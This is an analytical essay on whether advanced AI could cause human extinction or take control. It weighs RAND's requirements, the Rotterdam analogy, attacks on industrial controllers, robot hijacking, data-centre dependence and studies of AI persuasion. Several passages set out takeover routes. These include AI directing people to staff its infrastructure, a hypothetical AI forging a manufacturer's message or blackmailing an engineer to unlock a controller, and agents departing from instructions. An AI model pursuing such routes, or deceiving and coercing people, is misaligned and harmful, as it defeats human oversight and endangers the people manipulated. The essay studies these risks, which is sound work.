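The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. In its view, the researchers had tried to predict what something far cleverer than themselves would do.

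One can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, but even a grandmaster cannot win with only a king. RAND was trying to find out what an AI would have to work with. The Observatory's article gives no concrete example of another method, and readers asked for one when it appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong. This difficulty is common on that side of the debate. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, wrote in September 2026 that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same newspaper article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the scenarios as science fiction. Leaving aside whether technologies outside the three channels could fill the gap, the objection shows only that RAND's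 list may be incomplete.

The Observatory's more damaging objection is that RAND set too strict a test by requiring extinction, since those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By the Observatory's figures, the raid killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered.

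The arithmetic is correct, since 1,150 out of 9 million is about 0.013%, or one person in 7,800. Older counts of the deaths in the raid are nearer 900, which makes little difference. However, the raid came on the fifth day of an invasion in which more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died. Including them roughly triples the share, to about 0.04%, which still supports the claim that a conqueror can leave nearly everybody alive.

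The analogy is weaker than the figures suggest, because the deaths alone did not give Germany control. The Dutch army surrendered because Germany could also bomb Utrecht and already had troops in the country to occupy it. An AI that killed 1,150 people without such force behind it would have committed an atrocity without gaining control of anything. Germany's control was also temporary. The Dutch government carried on the war from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential only if people permanently lose any realistic means of reversing it, and five years of occupation falls well short of that. If an AI took over the whole world, however, there would be no outside armies to end its control.

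The occupation that followed the surrender is a better argument for the Observatory. With the help of Dutch officials, the occupiers registered, rounded up and deported the country's Jews, and the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of them. Controlling the population let them kill far more people than the bombers had. In a reply to a critical reader on LessWrong, the Observatory argued that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as past genocides have shown. It added that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry.

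That reader had objected that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could cause extinction. That is a fair defence of the report, but it gives less reason to be reassured by its findings. If losing control is easier to bring about than extinction, and makes extinction easier afterwards, then the difficulty of killing everyone in one campaign is only part of what matters.

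RAND has studied loss of control elsewhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and to design systems to be secure from the start. In a later exercise, RAND asked players to advise a president after a cyberattack. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had no known motive and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, undermining economies and armed forces.

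In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used past events that might resemble a takeover or extinction by superhuman AI to estimate a starting probability for each. The expected share of control over the world that passed to AI was far higher than the probability of extinction. Freitas Groff called the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgements, and the answer depends largely on which events are chosen as comparable. The result still points in the same direction as the Observatory.

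### What people would lose

This argument relies heavily on the term "control". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes the term more precise by separating two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do things, which money and technology both provide. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and other people become healthier. So even if AI systems acquired enormous power-to, people would not necessarily have lost power.

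Bales then distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. The power must be illegitimate because a basketball coach, for example, has power over the players without disempowering them. Incapacitation means that people can no longer obtain food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build a good life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

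Any of these losses can occur without the others. Bales imagines AI systems that build a civilisation across the galaxy and leave most of the Earth's resources to humanity. People would be disenfranchised, with no say in the broadest course of events, but they could still live well and govern their own affairs. Loss of control is closest to disenfranchisement, though it would probably also make domination possible. Bales treats extinction separately but notes that disenfranchisement would remove a protection against it, because people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions that affect it.

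An AI might want power over people for their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Bales points out that both motives apply only within a middle range of ability, a "Goldilocks zone", because a weak AI could not control people, and a vastly superior one might gain nothing from their work and have nothing to fear from them. AI might pass through this zone as it improves, or the zone might not exist. An AI beyond it could still ruin people's lives without giving anyone orders, by taking land, energy and materials they need. That danger depends mainly on whether the AI's goals are so broad that more resources always help.

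Even inside the zone, force may not be an AI's best method. Attacking people would invite retaliation, in which they would use any other AI systems they still controlled. The AI might do better to trade with people, just as countries often gain more from trade than from war. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if one accepts its premises, including that AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals of almost unlimited scope. But the arguments for those premises are speculative, and Bales leaves the question open.

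### Whether the physical limit still applies

Setting RAND's four requirements beside what an AI would need in order to take control shows which obstacles remain.

| Requirement | To cause extinction on RAND's account | To take and keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Must aim at killing everyone | May want power for almost any purpose |
| Control of physical systems | Must control the systems that do the killing | Must control enough systems, or enough of the people who run them, to make others comply |
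| Persuasion and concealment | Must keep them up until the killing is far advanced | Must keep them up until people can no longer reverse the takeover |
| Running without maintainers | Essential | Unnecessary while people continue to do the work |

The last row makes the biggest difference. An AI that rules people can have them staff its power stations and repair its computers. It could also have them build, openly and over decades, the machines that would eventually replace them. People could then help it acquire, one at a time, the abilities RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction.

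An AI that relies on people to act for it is still physically limited, because its orders matter only if somebody carries them out or suffers for refusing. An AI that controls a bank's computers is rich only while sellers accept its payments and courts and police protect its property. While it depends on human labour, people could stop it by refusing together, though each might have good reason to be afraid. The *Lancet* commission likewise thought that AI systems seeking to disempower people would be especially dangerous if they gained access to financial networks, key infrastructure or physical tools.

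AI could also cause vast disruption without gaining control in this sense. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might within months be capable of "taking over" the internet with a network of infected computers, and might do billions of dollars of damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched. If it did happen, nobody could control the agents, but they would not necessarily hold decisive power, because people could still run armies, farms and governments, though with great difficulty. As Axios summarised the expert view that month, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause humanity to lose control.

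AI's dependence on physical means offers the least protection against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues expect, because organisations would provide the physical interfaces and AI would not have to overcome their resistance. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions is not yet a loss of control. People often delegate decisions while keeping the means to take them back. The danger comes when they lose those means, for instance because people can no longer do the work without the AI, and that can happen without anyone dying.

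Even people who take the possibility of a hostile AI takeover seriously disagree about how many people would die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a self-described low-effort and very speculative post, predicts that a large fraction of humanity would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. Levin, in a reply on LessWrong, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back rather than passively let an expanding machine economy kill them off. Neither forecast is based on any precedent. Levin's point about resistance is still relevant to the Rotterdam comparison, because most Dutch people in 1940 could expect to survive a surrender, while people who expected an AI to exterminate them would have much less reason to stop fighting.

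## Machines that AI can operate, and whether they could run without people

People can stop a hostile AI by refusing to work for it only if machines cannot do the work instead. The effect of refusing therefore depends on how many machines software can already operate, and on whether those machines and the computers AI runs on could keep going without human labour.

### Equipment that computers already run

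The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, explains how computers control industrial equipment. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and sends a command to a valve, breaker, switch or motor to adjust what the sensor measures. The cycle can repeat many times a second, and nobody approves each command. The controller is often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) lists factories, water plants and power stations among the places that use them. Operators in a control room set the targets and watch the readings, and on a pipeline or power grid they may be far from the equipment.

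These systems used to have little connection to other networks. Companies then linked them to office computers and added remote access, which NIST warns has left them much less isolated. An intruder who reaches a controller may be able to stop equipment, damage it or interfere with its safety systems. False readings could also lead operators to take a harmful action themselves, in which case the attack would still work through a person, even though the machinery is computerised.

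Some of the barriers are physical. A one-way gateway lets data leave a plant's control network but not enter it. Some controllers can be reprogrammed only after an engineer turns a physical key, which software cannot do. NIST also advises companies to design their systems so that staff can fall back from automatic to manual operation.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid

The computer worm Stuxnet disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010. It was designed to get into the Natanz plant and make the centrifuges fail, and it could infect computers that had no outside network connection. Lewis (2020) cites leaks that described it as a joint effort by American and Israeli intelligence agencies. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay described it as the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a national border. But he thought it also showed how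 hard such attacks are, because turning software into a weapon was so complex that attack was harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assumed. In his view, such weapons might make strong states slightly stronger without making that power available to everyone.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional companies, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American government-backed security programme. The attacks came within half an hour of one another, but CyOTE traces the preparation as far back as May 2014, 19 months earlier. Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* describes about six months of undetected reconnaissance, in which the attackers learned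 how one of the companies controlled its network.

The companies sent field staff to the substations to switch them to manual operation and close the breakers, according to SANS, a security training organisation. They restored all the power within three to six hours, although the control system was still infected. The companies had to work under constraints for a long time afterwards, but E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated the effect on the power system as a whole as low, because only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers had lost power, and not for long.

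These attacks show that software can break or switch off well-guarded equipment, but the attackers needed months of skilled work to learn about particular installations. AI could weaken this limit, because many copies of a capable agent could study many installations at once. Preventing recovery would be harder for AI, since each electricity company has its own crews who know its substations. A company that dismisses these crews to save money loses that safeguard, and SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand.

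### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) records a July 2025 meeting in Washington where about fifty experts from government, industry and universities broadly agreed that AI had so far changed attackers' methods only incrementally. Criminals were doing well enough with familiar techniques. The experts expected that this could change as AI became able to carry out longer tasks.

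Industrial equipment was already under attack by other means. In April 2026 American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were targeting internet-connected controllers. Vicens (2026), in *Iranian hackers' targeting of US critical infrastructure has escalated*, reported that the hackers wanted to cause disruption inside the United States during its war with Iran. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the attacks had disrupted organisations in several sectors and that some had lost money.

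In August the NSA (2026), an American intelligence agency, and several other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens controllers in the United States. The targets included water treatment, energy, chemicals and food production. The NSA said possible effects included equipment damage and safety incidents. But Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* reports that the activity had consisted mainly of reconnaissance and testing, without confirmed destruction. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Several of the signatories sell security services,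 so they have an interest in the warning, but the government agencies had also warned about attackers using AI.

On 5 December the FBI announced that hackers were using AI to carry out various stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement. The campaigns had been under way since at least October and had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes faster probing of computer systems and theft of data, but mentions no damage to physical equipment. To damage an organisation's machinery, an attacker must do more than break into its computers. By the end of 2026 there was good public evidence that AI helped attackers break in, but much less that it could turn a break-in into lasting physical damage.

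A global catastrophe by this route would probably require long blackouts across several countries at once. NIST explains that losing electricity can disrupt fuel production, water treatment and sewage. People can manage without these for hours much more easily than for months. How long a blackout lasted would depend mostly on how much equipment the attack destroyed. A crew can close an open breaker in minutes, but replacing many burned-out large transformers could take a very long time.

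### Robots as a ready-made army

Industrial equipment can do only the job its builders designed it for. An intruder may be able to stop a pump, but cannot use it to repair a power line. General-purpose robots would remove much of this restriction.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if robots became common and somebody hijacked them. They count self-driving cars, drones, and household and business machines as robots, and estimate that millions are already in use. They worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AI with human-level general ability. Robots like these might be "one software update or hack away" from attacking people. The onboard computer matters because people could disable a remotely controlled robot by cutting its connection.

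Their most detailed scenario is an attack by vehicles and drones on the fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would endanger a million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had taken over the work and few trained people were left. This would be a national disaster, but far from a global catastrophe. The scenario assumes that AI with human-level general ability exists, that many robots share a weakness, and that nobody fixes it in time.

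Vermeer and colleagues suggest building specialised robots where possible, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Regulators could also require robots to receive updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, which would make it harder to hijack a million of them at once. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that most restrictions would have an economic cost.

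*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players advised a president about an attack by uncontrolled AI agents. RAND ran the exercise four times with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, the attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and affected self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. By the second round, the agents were taking control of factories.

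In every run, the players wanted to shut down the dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch them off without switching off everything else. The government would need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players thought that robots would need a physical off switch, since an intruder might already control the software. The players disagreed about how to treat China, because they might need its help against a rogue AI but would want to prepare for war if China had launched the attack. The exercise suggests that people could be unable to shut down machines quickly even if they owned every off switch. It is not evidence that such an attack is feasible, since the designers built the attack into the scenario.

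### Whether hardware or software holds robots back

The warning about a single software update assumes that robots' bodies are already capable enough and that they lack only the right software. If so, existing robots could become more dangerous overnight. If the main obstacle is their hands, batteries and joints, someone would have to build better robots, which would take years and be easy to notice.

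Richards and colleagues thought in 2023 that robotics lagged far behind AI, and some evidence suggests that software was much of the reason. Surgeons do delicate work through robotic arms, so those arms can make more skilful movements than today's AI can reliably direct. Better software has also improved what existing robots can do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews several examples. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2, a model trained on internet images and text as well as robot movements, handled unfamiliar objects and instructions better. Another model, V-JEPA 2, could plan simple movements for robotic arms in two laboratories after training on more than a million hours of ordinary video and fewer than 62 hours of robot video. OpenAI's Astra, the language model that painted with a robotic arm, is another example.

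Hardware problems also make it hard for robots to run without people. Parts wear out, sensors drift, materials spill or bend, and a robot cannot undo a physical mistake the way a computer can restore an earlier version of a file. Humanoid robots need hands that survive thousands of hours of work, and a successful demonstration does not show that their hands will last that long. Zhu and Cai conclude that existing experiments show what robots and automated laboratories can do within limits, but not that they can work reliably without supervision in ordinary surroundings.

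Connecting AI to machines has become easier much faster than the machines have become reliable. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to find and operate programmable laboratory and factory equipment. Early tests included microscopes, robotic arms and the alignment of lasers, but Zhu and Cai note that some failures still needed a human expert who understood the equipment. They also describe a study of AI systems operating a specialised microscope, in which systems that answered questions about the subject well did not always do the work well. The systems sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

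A small error rate matters more in physical work because jobs have many steps. Suppose replacing a failed part takes 20 steps and the robot cannot correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes 36% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% about 98%. A robot that could notice and fix its own errors would do much better, but that is one of the abilities for which Zhu and Cai find the evidence weak.

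Richards and colleagues' claim therefore still held in late 2026, though it had become less reassuring. The best robots in the tests described earlier were slow and often failed, while AI agents could do long and difficult jobs on a computer. But if software is the main obstacle, this gap could close in much less time than it would take to replace the world's robots, and the 2023 essay gives no reason to expect the gap to last.

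### What a data centre needs from people

Even an AI that could operate many machines would need computers to run on. The largest AI systems run in data centres, which need continuous supplies and a lot of maintenance. The last column of this table gives rough expectations, since nobody has tried leaving a large data centre and everything that supports it completely unstaffed.

| Need | Work people do now | If people stopped |
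|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, balance the grid and repair lines | Most grids would probably fail within days, and backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and chillers | Computers would shut down within minutes of a serious cooling failure |
| Spare parts | Diagnose faults and replace chips, drives and cables | Capacity would shrink over months and years |
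| New chips | Mine and refine materials, run chip factories and service their machines | Existing chips would keep working until they wore out |

An AI that killed its maintainers would therefore soon stop running, usually because the power would fail. This is why RAND included running without maintainers among the abilities an AI would need to exterminate humanity. The chips would last longer than the power supply. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced any, about a third would still work after ten years. A small installation with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years on the working chips, as long as its cooling also kept working. The argument that an AI needs people to keep it running is therefore stronger for an AI that needs an entire large data centre than for one that could run on a small part of it.

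### Before and after independence

Sceptics sometimes extend this argument to claim that a rational AI would never have a good reason to exterminate humanity. They argue that while an AI still depends on people, killing them would destroy it too, and that once it can manage without them, it will be so powerful that they pose no threat. They add that it would not need human bodies for raw material, since these make up a negligible share of the matter in the solar system.

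The argument is weakest in assuming that an AI would become independent of people and safe from them at the same moment. It might learn to maintain itself at a few well-stocked sites while people could still destroy those sites with missiles or build a rival AI. It could then survive without people, but they would still be a threat to it. People who understood this might attack first, which would make the period even more dangerous. Even an AI that people couldn't threaten could ruin their lives by taking the land and energy they need, as Bales noted.

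The first half of the dilemma fails if the AI does not value its own survival, as does the earlier argument that a prudent AI would preserve humanity. Such an AI's dependence on people would still limit the damage, because it could not keep hunting survivors after the electricity failed. That makes it more likely that some people would survive. But a disease it had helped to release would continue to spread after the computers shut down.

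A partial collapse is harder to judge. Suppose a catastrophe killed half of humanity but left one region with working power stations and enough technicians. Data centres there might run for years on the chips they already had, even if international trade in new chips had broken down. The AI would still be taking a large gamble, because it might not know which people and suppliers it could do without until something failed. NIST gives an example in which the loss of a communications network shuts down a power station and then causes blackouts over a large area.

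An AI might also avoid the dilemma by keeping people as workers, but that would protect only the people whose labour it needed and those who fed and trained them. The workers could still damage equipment or stop work, unless they were too afraid.

### Karnofsky's population without bodies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied to the objection that AI without bodies could not be dangerous. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems were trying to overthrow humanity together, but not that they were smarter than people. He argued that an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would be dangerous if there were enough copies of it. The copies could earn money through research or trading, recruit people, operate robots remotely, and eventually build military equipment.

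The estimate of how many copies there might be comes from a simple division. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it for an hour or a day, so a developer with enough computing power to train one can run a very large number. Karnofsky took figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated the cost of advanced AI partly by comparing it with the human brain. On Karnofsky's assumptions, training would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second:

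10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the first human-level system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow as the copies earned money, rented more computers and found ways to run more copies on each one.

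The estimate depends heavily on both inputs. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only the second figure to Cotra's central estimate reduces the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky points out that using Cotra's central estimates for training as well would give a larger total, because training would then take much more computing power. Even 30 million skilled workers would be a formidable workforce, so the argument does not depend on the exact figure. But it assumes that each copy could do a remote worker's job and that the copies would cooperate with one another against people. If many of them worked for people who wanted to stop the others, the outcome would depend on more than the number of copies.

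Earning money and building factories might also be harder than the estimate suggests. If hundreds of millions of AI copies offered to write software or analyse markets, the price of that work would fall. Even with enough money, the copies would have to wait for any new chip factory to be built. They could design one quickly, but construction workers would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines that suppliers delivered.

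Karnofsky compares the AI population to a huge and fast-growing number of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down human civilisation through the internet. The comparison leaves out a central part of the dispute, because people on another planet would have their own food, power and land, while AI systems would run on computers in buildings that humans own and supply. Karnofsky accepts that people could try to switch off the servers, but expects that a large AI population would probably find a way to prevent it.

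The argument is more convincing as an account of how AI's dependence might end. A large AI population would not have to seize factories if it could pay people to build them. Data centre owners would also have their own reason to automate repairs, because technicians are expensive.

### How much automation would remove the limit

The limit would disappear once machines ran the whole chain of production that Richards and colleagues described. An AI that only had to outlast the survivors of an attack would need much less of that chain, and with a large store of spare parts it might never have to make a chip.

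The first sign that these machines could run without people would be a data centre that operates for a year, through ordinary breakdowns, without anyone going inside. Its robots would have to find faults, replace parts and repair one another. The second would be a power supply that also needs no people. A large solar installation with batteries would be easier to automate than a coal-fired power station that depends on regular deliveries, or a grid whose lines come down in storms. If both existed at the same site, an AI there might keep running for years without people. It could last longer if the robots could also make their own replacement parts, and automated chip production would remove the last limit on how long it could run.

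Public demonstrations are a poor guide to whether machines could run without people. A video of a robot replacing a server shows that it can do so once, perhaps with a person standing by. Zhu and Cai recommend that developers test how a physical system copes with deliberate faults, faulty sensors and worn equipment before letting it run unattended for longer. Such tests would show how close machines are to running without people. Counting the robots in use would not show this, because even a million robots would soon stop working without the human mechanics they depended on.

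The protection people get from AI's need for their labour would also weaken well before automation was complete. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that ten million people now do the work that keeps AI running, including miners, chip makers, power workers and technicians. If machines took over 99% of that work, about 100,000 people would be enough. Those people could still stop AI by refusing to work, but it would be much easier to pay, threaten or deceive 100,000 people than ten million, and nobody else would be doing work that AI needed.

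## Persuading and deceiving people to act

As long as machines cannot do the physical work of a catastrophe, sceptics can rely on people to refuse to do it. The counterargument from persuasion starts from the same dependence on people and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. A person who acts on a program's output is a physical interface.
2. If people hold every physical step on a route to catastrophe, an AI could complete the route by getting the right people to act.
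3. AI can influence people well enough that somebody would take each step, and nobody who noticed would stop the plan in time.
4. People's hold on the physical steps therefore does not limit the destruction AI could cause.

Such a plan works only if somebody complies at each step and everybody else stays silent or speaks up too late. Nearly all the research is about compliance, although the argument depends on both conditions.

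### One request made in four ways

An AI might need an engineer to turn the physical key that unlocks an industrial controller for reprogramming. It could influence the engineer honestly or dishonestly, and a defence against one method may be useless against another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion.

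In rational persuasion, the AI gives the engineer relevant facts and sound reasons, such as accurate records of a fault that an update would fix, and leaves time to examine them. Manipulation bypasses the engineer's reasoning. The AI might exploit guilt over an earlier accident and press for an answer before anyone can look at the records. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief, for instance through a forged message from the manufacturer that describes a harmful change as a routine update. Coercion removes acceptable choices. The AI might threaten to publish the engineer's private messages, and the engineer could give in despite understanding the situation perfectly.

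A call to the manufacturer would expose the forgery but would not remove the threat. Rational persuasion would rarely get someone to help cause a catastrophe, because the facts would give that person reason to refuse. The exception is an engineer who already wants to cause the damage and lacks only a plan.

### Crowds that AI is supposed to have moved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, make the counterargument on the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They write that an AI with internet access could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking people, and that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Those cases show that someone can direct physical acts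 from a distance, but a crime boss usually goes to prison with an organisation already in place, including people who punish disobedience, whereas an AI would have to acquire one.

They also cite cases in which, they say, AI influenced large numbers of people without trying to. One involves GPT-4o, a model whose replies were warm and flattering. Many users were furious when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, as GPT-5 came out. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who credited the model with help through anxiety and depression, in a post that 10,000 people endorsed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reports that all of them had it again by 12 August.

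User protests delayed GPT-4o's removal but did not prevent it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*. Because the service has hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The episode suggests that attachment to an AI can make it harder to switch off. It is weaker evidence of whether people would do an AI's bidding, because these users were asking for something they wanted themselves.

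In another case, hundreds of people gathered in central Dublin on 31 October 2024 for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Euronews (2024) reported that a website publishing AI-generated news had made it up. The website's owner disputed this in BBC News' *Website owner says Dublin Halloween parade listing a 'mistake'*, blaming a writer who had reused the listing of an earlier parade without knowing that there would be none that year. The Irish Post's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade* quotes the owner's estimate that AI did 10% or 20% of the work. The owner had an interest in playing down AI's part, but if this account is right, a person made the error and it then spread on social media. One visitor told the BBC that the absence of barricades and police soon made the mistake clear.

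Yudkowsky and Soares's example of AI deliberately gathering people is better documented. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says four AI agents set out in 2025 to hold a story reading for 100 people in San Francisco, and 23 came. The agents wrote the story, made a sign-up form and found a host by posting a request on Twitter. They also spent four days looking for a mailing list that one of them had hallucinated, and the project's staff eventually told them to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. In *Primary Hope*, the host, Schiavo, recalls setting off for the park with a laptop and a satellite internet connection but no confirmation from the agents.

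AI agents have become far more capable since then, so their clumsiness in these cases is no longer very reassuring. The people's behaviour is more informative. A stranger volunteered to host a reading on the agents' behalf, knowing that AI had made the request, and did so even when the agents failed to reply. But hosting a reading or going to a parade is harmless and might be fun. None of these cases involved a request that people would have thought wrong.

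### Signing petitions

Experiments can measure how much an AI changes what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in the UK for two experiments. Each participant exchanged text messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. The control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. In the other groups, the researchers told the model to persuade the participant to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions came from organisations campaigning on issues such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates.

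The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisations by 8 pence on average. In a more tedious task, where people could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money, the conversations added only about two clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the petitions. The conversations may therefore have less effect on actions that take more effort.

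In both experiments, how well an approach changed people's attitudes did not predict how well it got them to act. The first compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between attitude change and signatures won was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though with so few points to compare, a moderate correlation could have been missed. But giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing their attitudes and the worst for getting them to sign.

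Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. If destructive acts followed the same pattern, an AI would do better to look for people who already sympathised with its plan than to try to convert an ordinary technician. Such people are rare, which supports the sceptics, but they are also the least likely to report the request.

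### Whether manipulation adds anything

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive when it manipulates people. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Some participants read cards that made a one-sided case. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of steering them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the aim but told it not to deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their final view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus they expected to receive.

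The model had the greatest effect on investment decisions, where it beat the cards both at changing people's choices and at getting them to stake part of their bonus. On public policy, it changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards, but not significantly more donations. On health, where participants thought they were choosing a product to swallow, it was not detectably better than the cards at getting them to pay for a trial. But the cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, and participants found the model repetitive on the subject, so this result may not mean that people are more careful with their bodies than with their money.

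In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they had not. The model was no more successful in these conversations when asked to manipulate, though it did better on one measure of belief in each of the other two domains. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, and attempts to vilify other people with more change in belief. These correlations are weak evidence about causes, since a model might appeal to fear only when somebody is already resisting.

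A developer could therefore train a model never to manipulate and still have a very persuasive model. Filters that detect threats and false urgency would miss much of what persuades people. The study's results in India differed from those in the UK and the United States on almost every measure, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how many people would comply. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to action even though their beliefs strengthened less.

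### AI against human persuaders

Con artists and recruiters already talk people into terrible things, so AI adds to the danger only if it is better, cheaper or more numerous than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concluded that AI was at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. In one trivia experiment it reviews, a conversation with AI moved people's beliefs by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for a conversation with another person. The gap was smaller, or absent, when people only read a text. AI-written propaganda shifted readers' views by about 21 points, and real covert propaganda shifted them by 23.

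AI has since beaten experts at persuasion as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. AI still changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Training the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

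Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it lost its lead but was still as persuasive as a trained elite debater. The advantage may therefore be smaller on the telephone, or with a busy person who reads only the first line, but software can hold many such conversations at once. Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

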